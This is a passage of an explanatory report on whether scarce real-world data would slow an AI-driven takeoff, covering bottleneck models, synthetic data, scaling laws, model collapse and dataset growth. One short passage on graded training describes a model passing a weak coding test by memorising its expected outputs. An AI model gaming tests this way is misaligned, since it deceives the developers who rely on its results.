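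This suggests fairly small gains for fields that depend on measurement. Jones expects superintelligent AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, since they consist almost entirely of thinking, but says that drug development and particle physics may speed up only modestly. If 80% of a data-gathering budget went to physical work that AI couldn't improve, the rule would allow a speed-up of about 1.6 times, compared with about 11 times if the share were 30%. The 1.6 is higher than the 1.25 in the patient study because researchers who save money on thinking can spend it on more measurements, whereas saving months on planning doesn't let them make patients recover sooner.

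Some evidence supports Jones's value for θ. An earlier study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and got a median of about −1. But that study looked at what happened when the people in a team varied, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. Jones also notes that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand. Yet economics, his own field, hasn't advanced anything like that much faster, so something else must have been holding it back.

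Davidson's assumptions are a little more favourable to AI. His best guess for the strength of bottlenecks corresponds to a θ of −0.5, for which the limit is 1/*u*³. This would raise the limit for the field that spends 80% of its budget on physical work from about 1.6 to about 2. So the two models disagree less about such fields than the overall conclusions drawn from them might suggest, and most of the difference comes from their assumptions about how much of the work AI can do.

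Jones's ceilings apply only to progress per dollar. In his model, doubling the research budget initially doubles the rate of progress, with or without AI. In fields where measurement takes up most of the budget, rising investment would therefore matter more than AI's gains in progress per dollar.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI that helps to improve itself, and treats data as a separate input to overall AI capabilities. In this model too, whether data becomes a bottleneck depends on how strongly the inputs rely on one another.

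### What AI researchers expect

People who work on AI have said surprisingly little about data gathering. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked each researcher to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replaced each employee of their company, increasing its thinking capacity 900-fold. The copies could do anything a person could do with a computer and the internet, and the compute available for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate.

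The researchers guessed that AI progress would become between 2 and 20 times faster, far less than 900 times. Most of them said the main obstacle was the time it takes to run computational experiments. Only one put much emphasis on real-world data. This researcher said that a lack of such data severely limits robotics, and that work on protein folding and the control of fusion reactors also needs real-world data to check whether a method works. Collecting this data would be extremely slow compared with the amount of thinking available.

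This is weak evidence about data, because the interviewers found the five interviewees through their own professional contacts and asked about the pace of AI research in general. A later set of interviews, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), found more concern about data. In five of those interviews, participants described the quality or quantity of data as a limit on building AI that could contribute meaningfully to research. One said that data "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". But a shortage of data could be a serious limit even if AI is good at gathering it, so these answers don't settle how much automation would help.

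### Chips also need factories and tests

Data gathering differs less from chip research than from software research. Every existing chip can run a better algorithm almost as soon as someone finds it, but a better chip design is useless until a factory makes the chips. Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction that take years. Researchers also have to test new materials and designs physically.

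Davidson's α of 0.3 for chip research is based on figures for research in general, in which people account for about 65% of spending, or perhaps as much as 90%, depending on how one classifies some costs. It therefore doesn't show that chip research needs less physical work than data gathering. Nobody seems to have made the same calculation for both chip research and data gathering, so any ranking of the two is partly guesswork.

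The answer would also differ between kinds of data, but chip designers have one advantage over many people who collect data. They understand the physics of their products well enough to find most mistakes in simulation before they make anything, which cell biologists usually can't do.

A high α does not necessarily mean slow progress, because high returns could make up for a small boost from AI. Chip research has always needed expensive equipment, yet its returns have been high, with an r of about 5. If some kinds of data gathering had similar returns, a contribution of 10% a year from AI could eventually add about 50 percentage points to the growth of output.

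### Robots

AI may eventually be able to do physical work. If robots could draw blood, prepare samples and repair sensors, developers could expand the physical side of data gathering without hiring and training more people. Robots could also work through the night.

In the formula, this would appear as faster growth in equipment. Suppose α is 0.8 and AI does half the cognitive tasks, but robots allow equipment to grow 50% a year instead of 17%. The total input would then double in about 16 months, slightly less than the 18 months in the example where α was 0.3. A high α would become an advantage because it is the weight on equipment, which robots would be expanding.

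This reply depends on when good robots become available. Building them takes factories and materials, and training them takes the kind of demonstrations that robotics lacks. If AI learns to do all thinking a few years before robots can handle delicate objects, most of takeoff could be over before robots make much difference to data gathering. Robots also couldn't remove the need for a patient's consent or make an illness run its course faster.

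### Fewer measurements

AI could also speed up data gathering by making each measurement more informative. In a medical trial, for example, patients' outcomes would vary even if they all got the same treatment, which makes the treatment's effect hard to measure. If researchers can predict beforehand how each patient is likely to do, they can subtract much of this variation. When the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes is 0.7, they need about half as many patients to measure the effect with the same precision. Better predictions would reduce the number further.

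The researchers in the Forethought interviews disagreed about how much better experiments could get. Two thought that better design would make the experimental part of an AI project only 10% to 15% faster, while two others guessed two to five times. One sceptic argued that many people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much anyone can improve. But they were discussing computational experiments, and there may be more to gain where measurements are expensive, because avoiding each one saves more.

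The researcher who worried about real-world data thought abundant AI labour would be best used for "improving your ability to get that feedback really fast". This might mean building laboratories very different from today's, with equipment that could keep up with far more thinking than human staff can do.

Researchers can sometimes avoid a long wait by measuring an early sign of the outcome instead. Regulators accept the amount of virus in the blood as evidence that an HIV drug works, so a trial doesn't have to continue until patients become ill. AI might find many more early signs like this. But researchers could rely on this one only because earlier studies had followed patients long enough to show that it predicted illness, and a new sign would need similar evidence.

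## The view that AI can make or do without much of the data it lacks

Developers might overcome a shortage of data without gathering more, contrary to what the arguments so far assume. They could have a model write the missing examples, or find a training method that needs fewer of them. Both would be progress in software, which AI should speed up more easily than the work of hospitals or courts. On this view, data gathering could stay slow throughout takeoff without slowing AI much.

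### Where synthetic data belongs

People sometimes disagree about data only because they classify it differently. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, classify synthetic data as software, along with training algorithms and ways of using more compute to get better answers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) groups larger amounts of similar data with compute and puts techniques for obtaining high-quality data under software. By these definitions, paying accountants to write 1,000 practice problems is data gathering, but having a model write the same problems is software research.

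So a forecaster who says that data won't hold AI back may expect the same things as one who says that AI will need enormous amounts of new data. They really disagree only if they differ about how much of the missing data software can replace.

The accounting also affects forecasts, because estimates of the returns to software research, r, come from years when datasets were growing. Researchers have also had more and more compute for experiments, so Forethought lowers its best guess for r from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2 for a future with a fixed amount of hardware. A fixed supply of outside data might justify another reduction, but Forethought gives no figure for it.

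### Generating examples and filtering them

Suppose a developer has 10,000 mathematics problems with known answers but few worked solutions. It has a model attempt each problem 50 times. A program compares the final answers with the known ones and discards the attempts with wrong answers. The developer then trains the model on the remaining solutions, and can repeat the process with the improved model.

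This can work even when the model is usually wrong. If it solves a problem only 5% of the time, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds. The filter keeps the successful attempts, which the model can then learn from.

The outside information is the seed set of problems and answers. The answers show which attempts succeeded, which the model couldn't reliably determine on its own. But a solution with two mistakes that cancel out will still match the answer, and the model will then learn from both.

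Ordinary prose has no answer to check, so developers often have a model rephrase a web page as, say, an encyclopedia article or a series of questions and answers. The information in the new text comes from the original page and from what the model learned from its training data. Some developers have a model write textbook chapters from a few keywords, so nearly all the content comes from the model.

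Synthetic data can help by using compute to make existing information easier to learn. A model usually extracts much less from a dataset than the dataset contains. Similarly, the axioms of geometry imply all its theorems, but a student who knows only the axioms still learns a lot from reading proofs. However, a theorem known as the data processing inequality implies that processing a dataset can't add information about the world it came from, so synthetic data can't supply a patient's blood pressure if nobody has measured it.

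### Learning from graded attempts

A reinforcement-learning environment needs a grader that can recognise a good answer, but it doesn't need to contain one. In one common method, the model attempts a task several times and the grader scores each attempt. The training program subtracts the average score from each score and makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in above-average attempts. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass, with 1 point for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing. This helps explain why developers pay so much for tasks of the right difficulty.

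In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a model can learn by practising on problems with checkable answers, without any worked solutions. The model had already trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text. After the practice, its accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%.

The outside information in DeepSeek's experiment was the original text, the problems and the grader. Developers can sometimes do without the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had a model invent short programming tasks and then solve them, while a Python interpreter checked the results. The interpreter still supplied facts from outside the model about what each program does. Board games need even less outside information, because the rules work as a perfect simulator. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone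 by playing against itself, and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

However, a grade contains little information. A pass or fail provides at most one bit (the information in a fair coin toss), and only about 0.08 bits on average if the model passes 1% of the time. Ordinary text, by contrast, gives the model something to learn from at every word. Graded practice makes up for this with a huge number of attempts, which is practical if each takes a few seconds of computing, but not if each takes a week in a laboratory.

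The method also depends on a good grader. If the test for a coding task checks only five inputs, a model can pass by memorising the five outputs, and training will reward it for doing so. More attempts make this worse, because they give the model more chances to find the flaw. Someone has to know enough about the task to write a better test.

### How far extra compute can replace data

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of data it trains on. The usual one is

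L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find the other constants by training many models and fitting the formula to the results.

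The formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which used over 400 training runs to work out how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. This produced the standard rule that model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion. A model with 67 billion parameters should train on about 1.5 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on about 216 trillion, which is not far below DePue's estimate of all useful public text.

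In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the original researchers' fitting program had stopped too early. They reconstructed 240 of the results from a published chart and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.817, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366.

We can use these constants to calculate what happens when developers have more compute but no more data. The calculation below starts with a model the size of Chinchilla, which the original researchers built to test their rule. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.974.

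| Training compute | Loss if model and data grow equally | Loss if only the model grows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.921 | 1.929 |
| 100 times as much | 1.886 | 1.909 |
| 10,000 times as much | 1.848 | 1.896 |
| Unlimited | 1.817 | 1.892 |

Compute is a good substitute for data at first, but becomes a poor one as compute grows. With ten times the compute, a developer that can't get more data still makes about 85% of the possible improvement. With 10,000 times the compute, it makes about 62%. That 10,000-fold increase is also Davidson's best guess for the gap in effective compute that takeoff has to cross. An infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's original 1.4 trillion tokens would be only about as good as one with eight times Chinchilla's size and data, which would take about 60 times Chinchilla's compute.

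The result depends on the constants. With the original ones, which Besiroglu and colleagues recovered to more decimal places, an infinitely large model would remove only 37% of the loss above E, compared with 52% in the table.

The formula also assumes that a shortage of data hurts small and large models equally. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* by training models of five sizes (72 million to 1.4 billion parameters) on four amounts of text (100 million to 400 million tokens). The shortage hurt larger models more, which makes sense because a very small model couldn't have taken in much more text anyway.

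*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of interaction in much larger experiments, with up to 6.4 billion parameters and 512 billion tokens. Increasing model size and data together lowered the loss by more than the sum of the effects of increasing each alone. The standard formula was accurate when the two were in balance, but its errors reached several per cent when they were far out of balance. The right-hand column of the table is therefore probably too optimistic.

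A more basic limitation is that D measures only the quantity of text, so the formula can't predict how well a model would do at skills its training data doesn't cover.

### Training longer on the same text

The easiest way to use compute in place of new text is to train on the old text again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how much this helps by training about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. In one comparison, a model trained on 44 billion tokens four times over ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion unique tokens.

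They replaced D in the scaling law with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes are then worth about 3.7 times the original data, sixteen are worth about 10.5 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times. Mixing in computer code also roughly doubled the effective amount of data, even for tests of ordinary language. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites similar evidence that good text in one language can partly replace scarce text in another.

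The formula overestimates the benefit of heavy repetition, because a model can eventually start memorising its training text and get worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff's team observed this but did not include it in the formula. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tests whether altering the training examples reduces the problem.

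Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get with only 200 million tokens but unlimited compute. Their baseline already repeated the text and used a well-chosen model size. Their two main changes were to increase weight decay and to train several models separately and average their predictions. Weight decay steadily pulls the parameters towards zero, which discourages memorising, and they raised it to about 30 times the usual strength for the largest models.

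Without the changes, a developer would need 3.75 times as much text to match the best combination Kim and colleagues trained, which was five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. The figure rose to 5.17 when they extrapolated to infinitely many infinitely large models. The first figure is better evidence because it comes from models they actually trained. Running several models at once takes a lot of computing power, but they kept 83% of the benefit of an eight-model group by training a single small model on text the group had written.

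The researchers report an even larger gain in data efficiency, 17.5-fold, in mathematics. Eight copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, each trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6% on three tests when used together. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. But the single model used the settings from earlier work, while the eight used improved ones. Better settings and repetition alone raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%, so the comparison exaggerates how much text the method replaces.

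Other techniques add less. Xu and colleagues hid random words in the training text while the model learned to predict what came next, which made it harder for the model to rely on memorised details. On top of strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. Combining such techniques may gain less than the sum of their separate gains. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes weight decay and averaging as competitors to pre-pretraining, an early stage of training that comes before ordinary text.

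Replacing data with compute can also take time. In experiments with up to 1.5 billion parameters and 3 billion tokens, *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that the best result could require an impractical number of training steps. Steps must run one after another, so adding chips speeds up training only up to a point. This delay would matter more in a fast takeoff, when developers would want to finish each model quickly.

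Developers can make most of these gains only once, while the demand for data keeps growing. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for pretraining, in which models learn from large amounts of text, grows fourfold a year. If model size and data should grow at the same rate, data should double every year. A 5.17-fold gain in data efficiency would then cover about 2.4 years of growth, after which developers would need another gain of the same size.

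It is less clear whether they could keep finding such gains, but video games provide some encouraging evidence. Forethought cites an analysis in which the amount of play that AI needed to reach a given score on Atari games halved every 10 to 18 months. It also reports an r of about 1.6 for this kind of data efficiency, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research more than doubled what AI could learn from the same data. If data efficiency on text improved at the same rate, it would roughly keep up with a yearly doubling in demand for data, and AI researchers might speed it up further. Atari games are a very narrow test, though.

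People also learn language from far fewer words than AI does. A child hears about 100 million words by early adolescence, while large models train on trillions, so much more efficient learning is clearly possible. But children also see and touch the things people talk about, and evolution may have given them a head start, so the comparison doesn't show that a model could learn as efficiently from text alone.

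### Rewriting real text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues later tested rephrasing on the same 200 million tokens, from 164,000 web documents, in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026). They had another model write up to 32 new versions of each document, trained a 300-million-parameter model on the originals and the new versions together, and tested it on real web text. Rephrasing helped as much as having 1.48 times as much real text, but the benefit levelled off at around 32 versions.

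Joining all the versions of a document into one long document raised the figure to 1.64. Inserting explanations of how each part of the original led to the next raised it to 1.80, with less sign of levelling off. Unlike some of the other techniques, this one also combined well with averaging several models.

But the model that wrote the new versions was Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That is 75,000 times as much text as the small model had, so some of the small model's improvement may have come from Llama's knowledge. Kim and colleagues argue that this isn't the whole explanation, partly because more capable student models benefited more from the synthetic text. They expect the method to work when a model rewrites its own training data, which is the case that matters for a leading developer that has already used most of the available text. They didn't test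 this because training a capable enough model from scratch to do the rewriting was too expensive.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared kinds of synthetic text by training over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. When there was a lot of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text by itself was no faster than web text, and textbook-style text by itself was clearly worse. Training text written by a model with about 8 billion parameters was as useful as text written by a larger model.

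These results support using synthetic text as a supplement, but they don't show that it can replace most real text. The advantage may also shrink as models grow, since Kang and colleagues found that a high proportion of synthetic text hurt larger models more, and that larger models seemed to benefit less from added textbook-style text.

### Kannegieter's objection

Trent Kannegieter, who reviewed Davidson's report around the end of 2023, objected that its equation for crossing the effective compute gap omits data quality and developers' continued access to data. He thought both could get worse. AI-written text was filling the web, authors were suing over copyright, and publishers such as the New York Times were withdrawing their articles from training datasets. He also thought actors, writers and doctors might organise to stop developers using their work. He believed any of these could delay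 AI by years, even if developers eventually overcame it.

The equation's software term probably covers some of this, but only if data keeps improving, which is exactly what Kannegieter doubts.

In his discussion with Davidson, Kannegieter agreed that breakthroughs in synthetic data would help, but questioned whether each synthetic example would be faithful to the real world. A generated medical record, for example, might describe a reaction that a drug never causes. He also questioned whether the examples as a whole would have the right distribution. Even if every record were realistic, a model trained mostly on records of common illnesses would learn little about rare ones.

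Where a grader can establish the truth, it can address doubts about whether AI-generated data is correct, but it does much less to ensure that the data has the right mix of cases. A filter that keeps only correct solutions will keep more solutions to easy problems than to hard ones unless the developer balances them. To balance generated medical records, the developer would need information from outside the model about how common each illness is.

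One commenter replied that developers already had more data and compute than they could use well, and that the limit was algorithms. He expected AI assistants to help researchers test more ideas and eventually discover designs that reason better and need far less data. Kannegieter accepted that such designs would solve the problem, but thought they were at least one major breakthrough away. He also said good data was already scarce for robotics and specialised knowledge.

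The experiments with limited text partly support the commenter because they show that ordinary training leaves a lot of information unused, but a gain of 4 or 5 times is much less than he expected. His argument depends on a discovery nobody had made when he wrote, though rapid automation of software research would make it more likely.

### Model collapse

Kannegieter compared training on AI-written text to photographing a photograph. If each copy keeps 90% of the detail in the one before, the tenth keeps 35% of the detail in the original. Researchers call this kind of deterioration in AI systems "model collapse".

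When each model trains on the previous one's output, rare things tend to disappear first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions an unusual disease, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes 1,000 sentences for the next model to train on. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If so, the next model can't learn about the disease and won't write about it, so later models won't learn about it either. Small errors also build up, because each model learns the previous one's mistakes as if they were facts.

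In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next version on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Keeping 10% of the original text in each generation made the decline much smaller. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) found a similar decline in generated images and could avoid it by adding enough new real images each time.

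Developers rarely throw away their real data, however. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compared replacing the old data in each generation with adding the new data to it. Collapse occurred only when the data was replaced. In a simple mathematical version, each generation of synthetic data introduces the same amount of error. If it replaces the old data, the total error after n generations is n times that of one generation. If it is added to the old data, the nth generation makes up 1/n of the data and contributes only 1/n² as much error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the total error stays limited however long the process continues.

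Mixing real text with model-written text can even improve a model. Kim and colleagues trained a new model on real text together with text written by an earlier model of the same size and design. The new model performed better, without learning from a more knowledgeable one. One theory is that the mixing has a similar effect to averaging two separately trained models.

The results at larger scale are mixed. Kang and colleagues found no deterioration with rephrased text, but mixtures that included textbook-style text showed some of the patterns that theories of collapse predict. Kang and colleagues tested only one generation, so they could have missed a weakness that builds up over many.

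Collapse therefore seems avoidable if a developer keeps its real data and mixes it with synthetic data. But a model can't learn about anything new from old data, and fresh human data is getting harder to recognise. A developer that pays people for examples may unknowingly buy synthetic data. Kannegieter cites a 2023 estimate that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, used language models to do them.

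### Answers that a computer can check

The case for replacing data with software is strongest in mathematics and programming. A proof checker such as Lean can test every step of a formal proof, so a developer can generate millions of attempts and keep only the valid ones. People or other models still have to select statements worth proving and translate them accurately into formal language. Tests for computer programs run in seconds but are less reliable, since a program can pass all of them and still not do what its users wanted.

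Law and business advice are harder to grade. Experts can write marking guides for another model to apply, but the guides only cover what the experts thought of. It may take years to find out whether a contract prevents a dispute or a marketing plan attracts customers.

This difference could affect the order in which AI learns skills. Much AI research is programming, so AI could become very good at it without much new data from the physical world. It could then help to design better simulators, laboratories and training methods for everything else. But takeoff isn't over until AI can make the decisions that nurses and plumbers make. Software that replaces data in mathematics and programming could therefore make the first part of takeoff much faster while the last part still takes a long time.

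Robotics is somewhere in between, because engineers understand the physics of solid objects fairly well. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube using about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The researchers randomly varied friction, the size of the cube and other conditions in the simulator to prepare the hand for reality. The real hand completed 60% of moderately scrambled cubes but only 20% of the hardest. The outside information came from the physics in the simulator and measurements of the real hand. A simulator is less useful for soft cloth or a cluttered kitchen, because engineers know less about what they need to simulate.

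AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, benefited from synthetic data. It learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured over roughly five decades. DeepMind then used an early version to predict about 350,000 more, kept the predictions it was most confident about, and trained a new version on these and the measured structures. The new version was more accurate. But the original measurements had to come first, and a confident prediction can still be wrong. For many other biological questions, such as how a drug affects different kinds of cell over several months, there is no comparable collection of measurements to start from.

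## How fast data is already growing

Davidson treated data differently from chips and algorithms because the amount of high-quality data wasn't already doubling every one to three years. Doubling at that pace means growing between 26% and 100% a year, so anyone with figures on data growth can test this claim. The result depends heavily on the kind of data and on whether the figures cover all existing data or only what developers use.

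### Why the starting rate matters

If AI and extra investment together triple the growth rate of an input that now grows 10% a year, the input will grow 30% a year and double in about 2.6 years instead of 7.3. An input that already quadruples every year doubles every six months without any acceleration.

| Growth now | Growth after acceleration | Time to double | Increase over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
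| 10% a year | 30% a year | 2.6 years | 2.2 times |
| 40% a year | 120% a year | 10.5 months | 10.6 times |
| 300% a year (quadrupling) | 300% a year (no acceleration) | 6 months | 64 times |

Compute quadruples every year, so the slowest input, which grows 10% a year, would have to grow 30 times as fast to keep up. Training text doesn't need to grow as fast as compute, because four times the compute needs only twice the data. To double every year, an input growing 10% a year would still have to grow ten times as fast, while one already growing 100% a year wouldn't have to speed up.

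### Compute and algorithms

Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026. Epoch AI estimates how many operations went into training each model and fits a trend to the top five. It also finds growth of 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more.

The supply of chips has grown more slowly. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The computing power a dollar buys has risen 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips because developers run more chips in parallel and train for longer.

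Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. One method is to track how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls from year to year. Another is to fit a formula that relates compute, capability and date across many models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models evaluated on different tests on a common scale. Its most direct comparison gives a central estimate of a tenfold gain a year, with individual results ranging from twofold to 400-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling price of using openly available models, removes the part due to cheaper hardware, and estimates a gain of about threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold from a 2024 study.

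In February 2026, a researcher in Epoch AI's newsletter reviewed these and other estimates and guessed that the rate is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times. The researcher also gave two reasons to doubt that algorithms alone explain such a high rate.

Some algorithms help more at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer designs in small experiments. Together, the innovations it tested cut the compute needed to match a modern model trained with 10^15 FLOP by a factor of about 8, whereas an earlier estimate for the whole field was a factor of 22,000 over a decade. Most of the gap seems to come from two changes that become more valuable as compute grows: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better split of compute between model size and data. A newsletter's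 extrapolation of the results to 10^23 FLOP gives an average gain of about 2.2-fold a year, but the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a factor of 100,000 lower.

The other reason is better data, a possibility that Forethought also raises. Six years of tenfold annual gains would make DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, although the two designs aren't that different. The newsletter argues that much of the improvement probably came from filtering web pages, generating examples and targeting data at the skills developers wanted. If so, the *quality* of training data has already been improving quickly. This weakens Davidson's caveat for data that developers can improve on a computer, but is little evidence about data that somebody still has to go out and measure.

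### Training sets

Training sets have grown much faster than the caveat suggests. Epoch AI estimates that those for language models have grown 3.7-fold a year, using models released since 2010. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates 2.4-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9 to 3.0, from a trend fitted to the logarithm of dataset size for about 80 large language models selected from a similar database. The difference probably comes mostly from the choice of models, since many early datasets were tiny.

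The lower figure better fits the largest models of recent years. Epoch AI lists about 0.37 trillion tokens for GPT-3 in May 2020 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025, an increase of about 2.5 times a year. The lower figure also fits the standard rule, under which a fivefold yearly rise in compute needs about 2.2 times as much data each year.

Since then, the largest disclosed datasets have stopped growing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports training its larger model on 33 trillion tokens, slightly fewer than for Qwen3. But that is more than twice the 15 trillion DeepSeek used for its previous generation, so individual developers may still be catching up with the largest datasets.

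One entry in Epoch AI's table suggests that datasets are still growing. It lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025. OpenAI didn't publish that number, which seems to be worked out from the model's training compute. If so, it would include repeated text and the model's own attempts at practice tasks, and wouldn't show that OpenAI had found 150 trillion tokens of text. The leading American companies rarely disclose the size of their datasets, so the apparent halt in growth may not apply to them.

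### The stock of human text

Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text is on the indexed web from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page contains about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, they got a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

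Judging by experiments on filtering, they then thought developers could use only 10% to 40% of this text without making their models noticeably worse. They also counted the benefit of training on the same text several times, which they capped at a factor of five. Epoch AI summarises the result as an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The 300 trillion includes repetition, though people often quote it as an amount of text. Without repetition, the filtered text comes to about 50 trillion to 200 trillion tokens.

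This stock grows slowly. Villalobos and colleagues compared several imperfect indicators and estimated growth of 0% to 10% a year. The amount of text on an average page and the number of internet users were each growing 2% to 4% a year. Google's index had stayed about the same size for a decade, perhaps because old pages were disappearing about as fast as new ones appeared. The average user also didn't seem to be writing more, since the number of tweets per Twitter user was roughly constant.

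Their estimate for the whole internet, including private messages and closed platforms, gives a similar result, so Davidson was right about human text. People uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, adding roughly 6% to 16%, before deletions, to an accumulated total of about 3,100 trillion.

Training sets could grow far faster than the stock of available text because developers started by using so little of it. GPT-3's dataset was equivalent to less than 1% of the good text on the indexed web. Qwen3's would be 18% to 70% of that text if every token were unique and came from the indexed web.

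Faster growth in the stock of text would only slightly delay its exhaustion. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if the stock grew 20% a year instead of 10%, after ten years it would be about 2.4 times as large as it would otherwise have been. Developers would use up that extra text with one more year of dataset growth at the historical rate. Adding all the text on closed platforms and messaging apps would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half, even if privacy concerns and the law allowed it.

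Paying people to write more wouldn't help much either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. This is a poor way to get ordinary text, but paying a few thousand experts for examples of a scarce skill could still make sense.

### Has the text run out?

In their original 2022 forecast, Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026. Their 2024 revision gave a later date, partly because researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be as useful as books and other selected sources. The team then expected developers to use the full stock of text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Developers would run out about a year earlier if they trained smaller models on extra data to reduce running costs.

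As of late 2026, no developer has disclosed a training set close to 300 trillion tokens. The revision took 10 trillion tokens as a typical size for the largest datasets in 2024. Growing 2.4-fold a year, datasets would have reached 58 trillion tokens by 2026, well above the 33 trillion in *DeepSeek-V4*. If growth resumed at that rate from 33 trillion in mid-2026, datasets would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2028, so the forecast could still be about right.

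Comparing compute gives a slightly later date. Villalobos and colleagues expected training a model on the full stock to take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. That is roughly 1,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model that Meta previewed in April 2025. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would reach that level in a little over four years, in 2029.

The pause in the growth of disclosed datasets has several possible explanations. Developers may be short of good text, or they may get more from using extra compute for practice tasks. They may also be choosing text more carefully, so that a model learns more from 33 trillion tokens in 2026 than it did from 36 trillion in 2025. We can't tell from the published figures which of these explanations apply.

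Some of the recent growth in data came from rewriting existing text, not from new human text. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia added three recent snapshots of the web to its English collection, but it got another 2.1 trillion tokens by having a model rephrase pages from 110 snapshots going back to 2013. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, from a collection for which the developers had generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens. By contrast, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists 173 billion tokens of fresh code from GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, which is only about half a per cent of a 33-trillion-token dataset.

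A token count can also miss improvements that matter. In one test for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, adding synthetic legal text to a smaller model's training raised its average score on legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7.

### Driverless miles

Data on driverless journeys had to be collected from scratch, so its growth is a better guide to how fast people can make new data. In February 2023, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, announced that it had driven its first million miles with no human driver (Waymo, 2023). By the end of June 2026, the total had reached 271.3 million, having grown about fivefold a year on average.

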